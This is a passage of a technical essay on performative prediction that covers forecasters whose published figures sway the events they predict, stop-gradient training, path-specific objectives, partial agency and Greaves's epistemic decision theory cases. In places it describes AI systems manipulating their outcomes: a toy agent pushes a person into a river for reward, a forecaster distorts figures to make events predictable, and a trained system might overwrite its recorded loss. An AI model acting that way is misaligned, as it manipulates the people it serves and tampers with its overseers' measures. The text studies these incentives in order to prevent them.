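The second possibility is a reasoner that knows its influence but has no interest in using it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to design an objective that has this effect. It represents the agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent may have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Some things, such as people's political beliefs, are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to control a delicate thing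 by calculating the reward as if that thing had the value it would have had under some default action.

The newspaper's forecast affects its score directly, because the score depends on the figure, and indirectly, by influencing depositors and so the event. Rewarding the forecaster with S(p, f(d)), where d is a chosen default forecast, removes the indirect effect. The forecaster's best announcement is then f(d). With a default of 0.5, it announces 0.64, and the real probability becomes 0.682. The forecaster has no incentive to influence depositors, but its forecast is still wrong, because it was calculated as if the newspaper had printed 0.5 rather than 0.64.

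The error disappears if the default is self-consistent, or if it is always the forecaster's latest forecast. In the latter case the objective is S(p, f(p₀)), as with a stop-gradient. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the standard proofs that learning converges require a default that does not depend on the agent's current policy. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient breaks this condition, so it has no general guarantee of converging. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless fit an earlier method of this kind, decoupled approval, into their framework. Decoupled approval rewards an agent according to an action other than the one it took, drawn from the same policy. Treutlein and Hudson note that it is related to small-step training.

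An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how an agent can respond to an effect without seeking it. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent whose objective treats the person's position on the path as fixed takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues then had this second agent act at random a tenth of the time. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it then took the short way, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. In the same way, a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient adjusts to how depositors have reacted but does not choose a figure to make them react.

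They also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted even under a system that made random recommendations, so an agent can still cause an effect when it has no incentive to.

The third possibility is that nothing in the system amounts to a judgement about causes, and "causal" describes only a pattern in the updates. The training program need not contain f. It can print a forecast, wait, record the outcome as 1 or 0, and calculate the slope of the score, treating that number as a constant. The slope is 2(1 − p) after a run and −2p otherwise, and its average is 2(f(p) − p). So the simplest way to train a forecaster on its own record already contains a stop-gradient, as Treutlein and Hudson observe, although other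 learning methods restore the influence term.

### Why training ignores some effects

*Partial Agency* (Demski 2019) gives a reason to expect systems of the third sort. Demski notes that in a Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy affects the payoff through two channels. It determines what the player does, and it affects what the other players do, because they know the strategy. The player maximises over the first channel and ignores the second, so finding the equilibrium means solving for a fixed point. S(p, f(p)) has the same two channels. Demski calls an agent "partial" if it uses only some of its channels of influence and "full" if it uses all of them.

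He regards causal decision theory as more partial than evidential decision theory, which treats more channels as legitimate. In the table of mixed towns, the stop-gradient gives lower values than both. When c is 0.2, it gives 0.70, compared with 0.78 for causal decision theory and 0.85 for evidential decision theory, so the trained forecaster is more partial than causal decision theory.

Partial agency puzzles Demski because a system that used every channel would apparently do better and should win out. His tentative answer is that learning assigns credit case by case. If a system gives up some accuracy on one question to make another easier, the gain on the second question reinforces whatever produced the good answer there, which need not be what made the sacrifice.

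In the running example, suppose the printed figure is a weighted average of the figures from many rival rules, and training gives more weight to rules that score well. Nearly all the weight is on a rule that gives 0.85, so the probability of a run is about 0.745. Another rule, with a tiny weight, gives 0.745. The first rule's expected score is −0.201 and the second's is −0.190, because the second benefits from the predictability that the first created without losing accuracy. The second rule gains weight, the printed figure falls, and the probability falls with it. Rules closer to 0.7 then have the advantage. Demski calls such rules parasites, and he later applied the argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses by their past success.

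Demski accepted an objection that Wei Dai raised in the comments on the essay. Training might yield a system whose goal is a low recorded loss, and a capable enough system of this kind could overwrite the correct answer in the computer's memory instead of predicting it. Ignoring effects on later questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will fit its beliefs to the world. Another commenter attributed partial agency to the assumption that training examples are independent of one another. Demski at first agreed but came to think this "a red herring", because Solomonoff induction does not make the assumption. He also limited his claim to what training rewards as long as "the rules of the game remain intact". In the essay, he warns that the concept of partial agency is probably confused.

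Demski adds that an indifferent selection process need not select indifferent agents. A training program that ignores the forecast's influence could still produce a forecaster that cares about it, for instance one that gives honest answers during training for its own reasons. We therefore can't tell from the form of the update which of the three descriptions is true of a given system.

### Evidence that would distinguish the descriptions

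All three systems announce 0.7 in the first town, so their accuracy there is no help. They would behave differently if someone changed what they know or what they can do. Four tests could separate them:

| Test | Mistaken reasoner | Path-specific reasoner | No view about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability of a run if the paper printed 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.745 | No answer, or one unconnected with its forecasts |
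| Show it what happened when the editor printed random figures | Moves to 0.85 | Stays at 0.7 | Stays at 0.7 |
| Let it add a notice that sways depositors | Uses the notice to make the event more predictable | Ignores the opportunity | Ignores the opportunity |
| Tell it that the influence function is now 0.35 + 0.3p | Moves to 0.5 | Moves to 0.5 | Stays at 0.7 until further training |

The third test assumes that the mistaken reasoner is wrong only about its figure and knows that notices work. It also assumes that the path-specific objective excludes every route through the depositors. In the last test, the new self-consistent forecast is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. A system that reasons about f could find this forecast without feedback, while one that has only a stored number needs new outcomes to change it.

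The simplest forecaster needs no test, because a single adjustable number can't represent depositors, influence or anything else. The question is open for a large language model, which can learn from text that warnings cause bank runs. The first test is the easiest to run on such a model but the least reliable, because the model's statements about depositors may play no part in how it produces forecasts. The second and third tests give better evidence because they are based on what the model does. The agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained can't help settle the question, because the experimenters wrote the path-specific objective themselves.

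The answer matters when the forecaster is asked new questions. Treutlein and Hudson caution that even if training sets the right incentives, the system may pursue a different objective when it generalises. The mistaken reasoner is the riskiest of the three for the newspaper, since it is honest only because it doesn't understand how its readers behave. It would start to distort its forecasts as soon as it understood this, and a better forecaster of bank runs is more likely to.

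## Beliefs that affect their own truth: five test cases

A private belief can affect what it is about, just as a published forecast can. Someone who is sure she can jump across a gap may jump better because of it. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves used five such cases to test which theories of choice give sensible advice about what to believe. Each case has an influence function, so we can also test a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient on them.

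Greaves was examining a research programme that uses decision theory to explain the rules of rational belief. Its background is epistemic consequentialism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines as, roughly, the view that what is right in matters of belief depends solely on how good the consequences are. For members of the programme, the good consequence is accuracy. In 1998, for example, James Joyce proved that, under a range of accuracy measures, anyone whose credences break the laws of probability could have had others that are more accurate however the world turns out. Such arguments assumed that the facts do not depend on the credences, and Greaves dropped that assumption.

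### Credences as acts

Greaves treats adopting a credence as an act whose value depends only on the credence's accuracy. In the notation for forecasts, p is the credence and f(p) is the probability that the proposition is true once someone has that credence. Her measure of accuracy is equivalent to the quadratic score, and she adds the scores when a case involves several propositions.

She considers three main theories:

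- The evidential theory judges a credence by its expected score given that one has it, which is S(p, f(p)).
- The causal theory uses the probability that the proposition would have if one adopted the credence. If the credence influences the facts, this is f(p). If the two are only correlated, it is the probability that one gives the proposition now, whichever credence one is considering.
- The deliberational causal theory makes the same comparison but requires an equilibrium of deliberation, so that the choice still looks best after one has taken it into account as evidence.

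As before, the stop-gradient forecaster settles only at a self-consistent credence, whether that credence influences the facts or is merely correlated with them.

### Promotion and Leap

In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers unconfident people. If her credence that she will be promoted is p, the chance that she will be is 1 − p, and she is too poor an actor to hide what she thinks. Her expected score is

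−(1 − p)(1 − p)² − p × p² = −(1 − p)³ − p³.

Alice's expected score is −1 at a credence of 0 or 1, −0.37 at 0.3 or 0.7, and reaches its maximum of −0.25 at one half. The evidential and causal theories agree because her credence causally influences the promotion. Deliberation changes nothing, since the effect of each credence is the same whatever Alice expects to choose. The stop-gradient forecaster also settles on one half, the only self-consistent forecast.

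The agreement depends on the answer being exactly one half. With the earlier self-defeating influence function, 0.91 − 0.3p, all three of Greaves's theories would recommend 0.66, which maximises the score, but the stop-gradient forecaster would announce 0.7.

In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. The influence function is f(p) = p, so every credence is self-consistent. His expected score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5, −0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. Under all three theories, he should be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fail.

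The stop-gradient slope is 2(p − p), which is zero everywhere, so training leaves the forecaster wherever it started. Even so, its current credence scores strictly better than any alternative. At a credence of 0.6, the probability of success is 0.6, and against that probability a forecast of 0.6 scores −0.24 while a forecast of 1 scores −0.40. If something moved the forecaster to 0.61, then 0.61 would score best. This conflicts with Greaves's theories only over whether 0.6 is a mistake, since 0 and 1 are self-consistent too. Greaves reports feeling pulled both ways, because only certainty guarantees a perfect match with the truth, but any credence matches the chances.

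### Arrogance and Embezzlement

In Arrogance, a man must decide how confident to be that he is arrogant. Thinking oneself modest is a symptom of arrogance, so if he has credence p that he is arrogant, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − p. The influence function is the same as in Promotion, but his credence does not affect his character.

For Promotion, the same calculation leads the evidential theory to recommend a credence of one half. The causal theory treats his arrogance as a settled fact. If he begins with a credence of 0.3, the theory holds the probability at 0.3 and recommends keeping that credence. But keeping it is evidence that he is arrogant with probability 0.7. If his credence is 0.7, the theory recommends 0.7, which is evidence for 0.3. Similarly, in the Psychopath Button, Johnny's decision to push gave him a reason not to. The deliberational theory recommends one half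 because that is the only credence that agrees with the evidence that having it provides.

The Embezzlement case is the counterpart of Newcomb's problem. A woman has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen money. The colleague, an excellent predictor of what she believes, may already have scrambled some files that she has since read. The chance that he did equals the credence he predicted she would have in his guilt. If the files are intact, the n statements in them are true, and if he scrambled them, each statement is as likely to be false as true.

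Let p be her credence that he is guilty, and suppose that he predicts it perfectly. Each statement then has probability 1 − p/2. If she gives the statements that credence, her expected score is

−(1 − p)² − n × (p/2)(1 − p/2) = −1 − (n/4 − 1)(2p − p²).

Her score is −n/4 if she admits what she knows (p = 1) and −1 if she denies it completely (p = 0). When n is greater than 4, the score is highest at p = 0. With ten statements, for example, she scores −2.5 by admitting what she knows and −1 by denying it, so according to the evidential theory she should be certain that a man she knows to be guilty is innocent.

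On the causal theory, she should be certain of his guilt and leave her credences about the files as they are, because denying his guilt would lose her a point and could not unscramble the files. If she previously thought there was a 40 per cent chance that he had scrambled them, she would give each statement 0.8. But her certainty is evidence that he foresaw it, so the files are almost surely scrambled. On the deliberational theory, she takes this evidence into account and gives each statement a credence of one half. The stop-gradient forecaster reaches the same credences, and both score 1.5 points less than the evidential reasoner, just as two-boxers leave with less money than one-boxers.

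### The imps and the epistemic bribe

In Greaves's fifth case, the agent's credence influences what happens causally, rather than being predicted. Emily is in the Garden of Epistemic Imps, with a child playing in plain view. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child before her is p, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − p/2.

The scores are the same as in Embezzlement with n = 10. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out, and her expected score is −2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child before her, all ten will come out, she can predict this perfectly, and she scores −1. Philosophers call such an offer an epistemic bribe, meaning a gain in accuracy on many questions in return for believing an obvious falsehood on one. Because the credence now causes the outcome,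 the causal theory gives the same verdict as the evidential one, and deliberation gives Emily no reason to change her mind. On all three theories, she should take the bribe.

A stop-gradient forecaster refuses it even if training starts it off with the bribed credences. Here each update moves a credence by a tenth of its slope:

| Update | Credence in the child in view | Credence in each of the ten | Real chance for each of the ten | Expected score |
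|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.64 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.82 | −2.14 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

At the start, the forecaster's credences about the ten children are exactly right, so training changes only its credence about the visible child, which is too low. The first update raises that credence and lowers the expected score, because the ten children become harder to predict. The slope used for the update omits this effect. With an ordinary gradient, the slope for the credence about the visible child would be 2 from the gain in accuracy minus 5 from the effect on the ten children, or −3, so training would hold the credence at 0.

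Under the logarithmic score, certainty in a falsehood carries an infinite penalty, so Emily would never lower her credence to 0, but she would still do best by lowering it to about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein note in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that for any measure of accuracy, someone could devise a case in which taking the bribe improves overall accuracy.

### The verdicts compared

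The table assumes ten side propositions in the last two cases. The first number in those rows is the credence in the known fact, and the second is the credence in each side proposition.

| Case | Link from credence to truth | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational causal | Stop-gradient forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Cause | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | Cause | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
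| Arrogance | Evidence only | 1/2 | The credence he starts with | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | Evidence only | 0; 1 | 1; no change | 1; 1/2 | 1; 1/2 |
| Imps | Cause | 0; 1 | 0; 1 | 0; 1 | 1; 1/2 |

Treutlein and Hudson matched Greaves's causal theory with deliberation to their oracle game, and so to the stop-gradient forecaster. The match holds for Arrogance and Embezzlement, where the credence is only evidence about the facts. These are the acausal links they had in mind. The match fails for Leap and Imps, where the credence causally affects the facts. Promotion seems to be an exception, but only because the honest credence and the highest-scoring credence are both one half.

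If Emily reasons causally, she can't treat the imps as the other player in that game, because they read her mind before they act. If she also cares only about her score, she is like a forecaster that moves first.

### Judging the belief or judging the act

The deliberational theory does well in most of Greaves's cases, but none of the theories she considered gives the intuitive verdict on the bribe in Imps. She concluded from this case that epistemic consequentialism doesn't fit the ordinary notion of rational belief.

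Konek and Levinstein defend the programme by distinguishing how well a set of credences fits the world from how much accuracy a person would produce by adopting it. Her theories treat these as one question. If Emily has taken the bribe, she knows that credence 1 for all eleven children would fit the world better than her own credences do, but she also knows that trying to adopt it would make her less accurate.

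They argue that only fit with the world matters for rational belief, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record and are good if they fit the world, while actions are good if they make the world fit our desires. So even if God's belief that there is light brings light about, the belief is valuable because it is then true, not because of what it caused.

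Their formula for evaluating the adoption of p as an act weights p's accuracy in each possible world by the probability that world would have if one adopted p. Their formula for evaluating p as a state uses one's current probabilities instead, which are the same for every candidate. In the notation for forecasts, the first quantity is S(p, f(p)) and the second is S(p, f(p₀)), the stop-gradient objective. Their verdicts on Promotion, Leap and Imps are therefore those in the last column of the table.

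Once Emily has taken the bribe, she gives probability 0 to the child she can see. If she used that number to estimate accuracy, her own credences would look best to her, as any coherent credences would to the person who held them, because the quadratic score is strictly proper. Konek and Levinstein therefore require an agent who knows the objective chances to use them instead of her own credences when the two conflict. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because someone could devise a case in which Emily benefits from being wrong about the chances themselves. A forecaster in training doesn't need the principle, because its score is computed from actual outcomes.

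Greaves had considered a theory of this form and rejected it because its recommendations depend on how one divides up the possible states of the world. Suppose Alice currently thinks she has a 0.3 chance of promotion. If the two states are that she is promoted and that she isn't, the formula recommends a credence of 0.3. If each state instead specifies what chance of promotion each possible credence would give her, Alice knows which state is actual, and the formula recommends 0.5. Causal decision theorists avoid the problem by always using states of the second kind.

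Konek and Levinstein reply that every plausible theory has to pick a division, because someone who is certain of one thing and unsure of another expects to be perfectly accurate only about the first. They pick the finest division the agent can distinguish, because it determines the accuracy of all her credences. The choice is easier to justify for a newspaper, because the trainer picks the event to score and readers want to know about that event.

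They also question whether adopting a credence is a definite act at all. Suppose Emily could reach the same credence by either of two mental routes, and the imps respond to only one of them. A theory that evaluates acts would rank the routes but not the credence itself. It would also have to rank acts such as building a particle collider or reading one's sister's diary by the accuracy each would bring, yet nobody thinks that leaving a diary shut makes one's beliefs irrational.

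Critics may still ask how accuracy can be the goal when the recommended credences are sometimes less accurate than other available ones. Konek and Levinstein compare two ways to give a partner a present that she wants: buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want them, or paying attention to what she already wants. The pill will probably produce a better match, but a good giver fits the present to the person. A score-maximising forecaster is like the giver with the pill.

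### Whether accuracy explains the refusal

Others accept the same verdicts but doubt that accuracy explains them. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, uses a case much like Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. Before hearing this, you would have given yourself an even chance on the supposition that it was true. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, therefore requires you to now have a credence of one half. But that credence has an expected score of −0.25, whereas certainty either way guarantees a perfect score. So maximising expected accuracy, as decision theorists understand it, conflicts with conditionalization.

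Epistemologists had thought they could derive conditionalization from expected accuracy. Carr points out that the quantity they used holds the probabilities fixed while the credence varies, and calls it "nonconsequentialist expected accuracy". She prefers rules based on this quantity because they preserve the laws of coherent belief, but she thinks it can't be the expected accuracy of a credence in any ordinary sense. S(p, f(p₀)) scores the credence p against the probability f(p₀), but if someone held p, the probability would be f(p). She writes that such rules are "just so much uninterpreted formalism" without an interpretation and a justification.

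In forecasting, S(p, f(p₀)) can be interpreted as the expected score of a rival who privately forecasts p while the public responds to p₀. In the garden, it would be the accuracy of an observer whose mind the children can't read. The quantity is then a real expected score, but it is the observer's, so Carr could still ask why Emily should believe what the observer ought to believe. That kind of question is easier to answer for a newspaper that only wants an accurate figure.

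Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, is less sure that the bribe refutes the view that we should adopt the credences we expect to do the most epistemic good. He compares this view to consequentialism in ethics, which is simple and principled and gets many ordinary cases right. When such a theory gives a strange verdict in an unusual case, it may be hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or the verdict is correct.

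Caie's own objection is that the view fails in much more ordinary cases. To calculate the expected value of adopting a credence, an agent needs credences about what would happen if she adopted it. If she lacks the concepts to consider some of the possibilities, the expected value can be undefined. Caie argues that the view must then permit every credence, forbid every credence, or give no verdict, even where some credences are plainly more reasonable than others. A stop-gradient avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require working out what would happen under another credence. In Arrogance, even the simplest forecaster would reach one half if its updates were small enough.

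### Whether the credence would still be right

Joyce brought Jeffrey's idea into this debate in *Accuracy, Ratifiability, and the Scope of Epistemic Expected Utility Theory* (2018). Ratifiability rules out the bribe only if the test ignores how Emily's credence influences the other children's chances. Suppose Emily is sure she will deny seeing the child. If she takes into account how the imps would respond, changing to honest credences would lower her score from −1 to −2.5, so the bribe is ratifiable. If she holds the other children's chances at 1, believing in the visible child as well would raise her score from −1 to 0, so the bribe is unratifiable. Jeffrey's condition gives the second result because it assumes that acts do not influence states.

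Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, defends counterfactualism, the principle that you should believe what it would be best to believe. This principle at first seems more favorable to the bribe. Roth argues for it with beliefs that undermine themselves. Suppose a speaker's past talks suggest that he will finish on time if he doesn't believe he will, and run over if he does. He doesn't currently believe it, so his evidence supports the claim that he will finish on time. But if he came to believe the claim, it would be false.

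Roth derives a requirement he calls normative invariance from such cases. You should believe something only if it would still be true that you should believe it once you did. This is close to the demand that a forecast remain correct after it is announced. A rule requiring the speaker to believe whatever his present evidence supports would violate normative invariance.

To refuse bribes, he adds that causing other good beliefs doesn't make a belief better. Emily's denial is false, and her accurate beliefs about the other ten children can't make up for it. By contrast, Roth notes, Richard Pettigrew thinks Emily should take the bribe. Pettigrew suggests that our intuition against it comes from applying a good rule of thumb, that beliefs should follow the evidence, where it fails. Roth objects that, by the same rule, believing "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it" should seem fine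 when the evidence supports both halves, but it seems absurd.

Roth's principle still lets a belief benefit from its effect on its own truth. He states it for outright beliefs. If we extend it to credences, the result depends on how we define "best". In the running example, f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, and the credence with the highest quadratic score is 0.85. A counterfactualist who used that score to define "best" would refuse the bribe but still distort the forecast.

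Caie mentions a rival proposal, that a credence is better the closer it is to the objective chance. On that measure only 0.7 is perfect in the running example. In Imps, honest credences would be perfect and taking the bribe would lose Emily a full point, so she would refuse it even if she counted every effect of her credences. This amounts to Boeken and colleagues' remedy of scoring only the inaccuracy. The proposal would allow any credence in Leap, as a stop-gradient does. So Emily accepts the bribe under Greaves's theories partly because Greaves measures accuracy by closeness to the truth, which rewards making events predictable.

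Roth also objects to separating the belief from the act of adopting it. He thinks saying you should *choose* to believe an obvious falsehood is no better than saying you should believe it. He also charges that Konek and Levinstein must tell an investigator who doesn't yet believe that Artie is guilty to believe the absurd conjunction, since it is true and well supported as things stand. Given the investigator's present state, they would indeed rate a state that includes the conjunction above his own.

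But they count a state as rational only if a person in it has no reason to prefer another. An investigator who believed the conjunction would believe that Artie did it, so the conjunction would be false and he should prefer not to believe it. He passes their test if he believes that Artie did it and rejects the conjunction. Roth's objection applies to the advice given after one round of deliberation, but not to the state that further rounds would leave unchanged.

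In some cases the rounds never settle. In Konek and Levinstein's variant of the Alice case, her boss is sure to promote her if her credence that he will is below one half, and sure not to otherwise. Below one half she should prefer a credence of 1, and at one half or above she should prefer 0, so every credence is irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and compare it to a choice between two buttons. A machine reads Betsy's preferences and always makes the button she doesn't prefer pay more. If she has no preference, one button still pays more, and she ought to prefer it. They attribute such cases to the world rather than to a flaw in their standard. If a forecaster in training faced such an influence function, no forecast would be self-consistent.

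## When self-consistent forecasts exist and which ones are stable

In Konek and Levinstein's example, Alice's boss promotes her only if she doubts that he will, so no credence she could have about the promotion would be right once she held it. The bank has three self-consistent forecasts, and the running example f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p has one. The shape of the influence function determines how many self-consistent forecasts exist, and its slope at each one determines whether training converges to it.

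### Where the graph of f meets the diagonal

If f is continuous, at least one forecast is self-consistent. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it equals zero at some p, and that p is a self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to reach the same conclusion.

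Economists had found this argument by the 1950s. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself. Two 1954 papers replied to him with fixed-point theorems. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, while Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that these papers proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them, but did not show how to find such forecasts.

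There is only one self-consistent forecast if f is a contraction, meaning that the real probability always moves by at most some fixed fraction L < 1 of the change in the forecast. If two different forecasts p and r were both self-consistent, f(p) and f(r) would be exactly as far apart as p and r, which a contraction does not allow. A continuous f that falls as p rises also has exactly one self-consistent forecast, even if it falls too steeply to be a contraction, because its graph meets the diagonal exactly once.

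*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, citing Henshel (1995), think the assumption of continuous reactions misrepresents social life, so the 1954 proofs rarely apply. Jumps occur wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a threshold. Data from Wisconsin public schools show that the actual probability of graduating jumps at that threshold.

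Suppose a student has a 0.5 chance of graduating without help and a 0.8 chance with it. If the school helps everyone whose forecast is below 0.6, no forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast below 0.6 makes the probability 0.8 and any other makes it 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.4, a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, and with a cutoff of 0.9, a forecast of 0.8 is. A jump in f, the probability that results from each forecast, can rule out a self-consistent forecast only if it takes f from above the diagonal to below it.

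An upward jump can't rule out a self-consistent forecast. If f never falls as p rises, one exists no matter how many jumps there are. Consider all the forecasts with f(p) ≥ p, and let p* be the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Since f never falls, f(p*) is at least as large as each of these forecasts, so f(p*) ≥ p*. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(p*)) ≥ f(p*), so f(p*) is itself one of these forecasts and can't exceed p*. The two are therefore equal. This means a self-consistent forecast always exists when alarm makes the event more likely, but may not exist when people act on warnings to prevent it.

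### Drawing the forecast at random

Alice's case, in which f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, is the simplest example with no self-consistent forecast. Perdomo and colleagues used the same function to show that a stable forecast may not exist. Full retraining that starts at 0 moves to 1, then back to 0, and keeps alternating forever.

Death in Damascus has the same structure, and an agent in it can end in a mixed state. For a forecasting version, suppose the forecaster may announce only 0.4 or 0.6, and let c be the chance that it announces 0.4. Suppose also that the world responds to c, so that the event has probability c whichever number the forecaster announces. Under the quadratic score, announcing 0.4 has an expected score of −0.16 − 0.2c, and announcing 0.6 has one of −0.36 + 0.2c. These are equal at c = 1/2, so the even mix is an equilibrium. If c is higher, 0.6 has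 the higher expected score, and if c is lower, 0.4 does.

But if the world reacts to the number drawn, the event happens whenever the forecaster announces 0.4 and never when it announces 0.6.

| | World reacts to the odds | World reacts to the number drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event after 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of the event after 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected score of the number drawn | −0.26 | −0.36 |
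| Expected score of the other number, given the same event | −0.26 | −0.16 |

In the right-hand column, whichever number the forecaster announces, it has reason to prefer the other one. This applies to a forecast printed in a newspaper, because readers see the number but not the probabilities the forecaster used to choose it.

Even when the world reacts to the odds, the mix is an equilibrium only because the forecaster can't announce 0.5. The error shrinks as the permitted forecasts get closer to 0.5, and a mix of 0.49 and 0.51 is off by only 0.01.

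The same condition appears in the theory of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 70 per cent of the occasions when it announces 0.7, and likewise for every other number. Someone who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can use Alice's rule to prevent any forecaster that does not randomise from being calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster that randomises can become approximately calibrated in the long run, however the outcomes are chosen, as long as the person choosing them can't see each random draw first.

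Perdomo drops this restriction and lets the outcome depend on the number drawn. He shows that randomised forecasts can still pass a chosen collection of tests. Each test weights the forecaster's errors by some function of the forecast and the circumstances, and asks whether the weighted errors average out to nearly zero. Take Alice's rule and an even mix of 0.499 and 0.501. The outcome exceeds the forecast by 0.501 half the time and falls short by 0.501 the other half:

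- If every error has weight 1, the average is exactly 0. Perdomo identifies this test with the standard that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used.
- If each error has the forecast itself as its weight, the average is about −0.0005.
- If errors have weight 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 otherwise, the average is about 0.25.

A test with smoothly varying weights gives 0.499 and 0.501 almost the same weight, so errors in opposite directions cancel. But a reader who knows how the forecaster works can distinguish the two forecasts and will learn from 0.499 that the event is certain. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, the forecast is almost as wrong as a forecast of one half can be.

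Randomised models are stable in a similarly limited sense. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. For Alice's rule, an even mix of 1/2 − a and 1/2 + a has an expected score of −(1/2 + a)². A constant forecast of 1/2, judged on the same outcomes, would score −1/4, which is better by a + a². This difference is 0.11 for the mix of 0.4 and 0.6 and about 0.01 for the mix of 0.49 and 0.51. It never reaches zero, because a can't be zero without making the event impossible. Farina and Perdomo show that if the loss is convex (its graph curves upward or is straight), mixtures can get as close to stability as desired, however the models influence the data, but an exactly stable mixture may not exist.

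### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

A self-consistent forecast is of little use if training moves away from it. With the quadratic score, small-step training with learning rate η replaces p by

p + 2η(f(p) − p).

Let p* be self-consistent, and suppose the current forecast is p* + e for some small error e. Near p*, the graph of f is almost a straight line, so f(p* + e) is about p* + f′(p*)e. The gap f(p) − p is then about −(1 − f′(p*))e, and after the update the error is

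[1 − 2η(1 − f′(p*))] × e.

The error shrinks towards zero if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires f′(p*) < 1 and η < 1/(1 − f′(p*)). If f′(p*) is above 1, that number exceeds 1 for every positive η, so the error grows however small the steps are. In the running example, with slope 0.3 and η = 0.05, each update reduces the error by 7 per cent.

Full retraining replaces p by f(p), which is the same update with η = 1/2. It multiplies the error by f′(p*), so it converges when the slope is between −1 and 1. Both methods move away from a forecast that strongly reinforces itself (slope above 1), but only full retraining moves away from one that strongly defeats itself (slope below −1). A slope of exactly 1 doesn't determine whether the forecast is stable. In Greaves's Leap, for example, f(p) = p, so the forecast never moves.

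### The bank's three forecasts

For the bank, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). At a self-consistent forecast, the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of its distances from the other two, with their signs:

- at 0.1, 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4
- at 0.6, 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225
- at 0.9, 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64

So 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby forecasts and 0.6 repels them. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the real probability is lower than the announced one, so each correction lowers the forecast. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it is higher, and each correction raises the forecast. Full retraining from either side of 0.6 gives:

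| Round | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

Every forecast that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and every forecast that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. Training in small steps slows the move away from 0.6 but doesn't prevent it. A small deviation from 0.6 doubles in between three and four rounds of full retraining, and in about 31 rounds of small-step training with η = 0.05.

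A forecaster that started at exactly 0.6 would stay there only if each update used the true probability. If it learns from single outcomes with η = 0.05, a run raises the forecast to 0.64 and the absence of one lowers it to 0.54. These changes average to zero, but either one moves the forecast off the balance point, and from then on the average correction moves it further away.

### A forecast that strongly defeats itself

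Now let f(p) = 2 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1, so that the event is certain if the forecast is 1/3 or less and impossible if it is 2/3 or more. The only self-consistent forecast is 1/2, where the slope is −3, so each full retraining triples the forecast's distance from 1/2 and moves it to the other side, until it reaches the cutoff. Starting from 0.51, the forecast goes to 0.47, 0.59, 0.23 and 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

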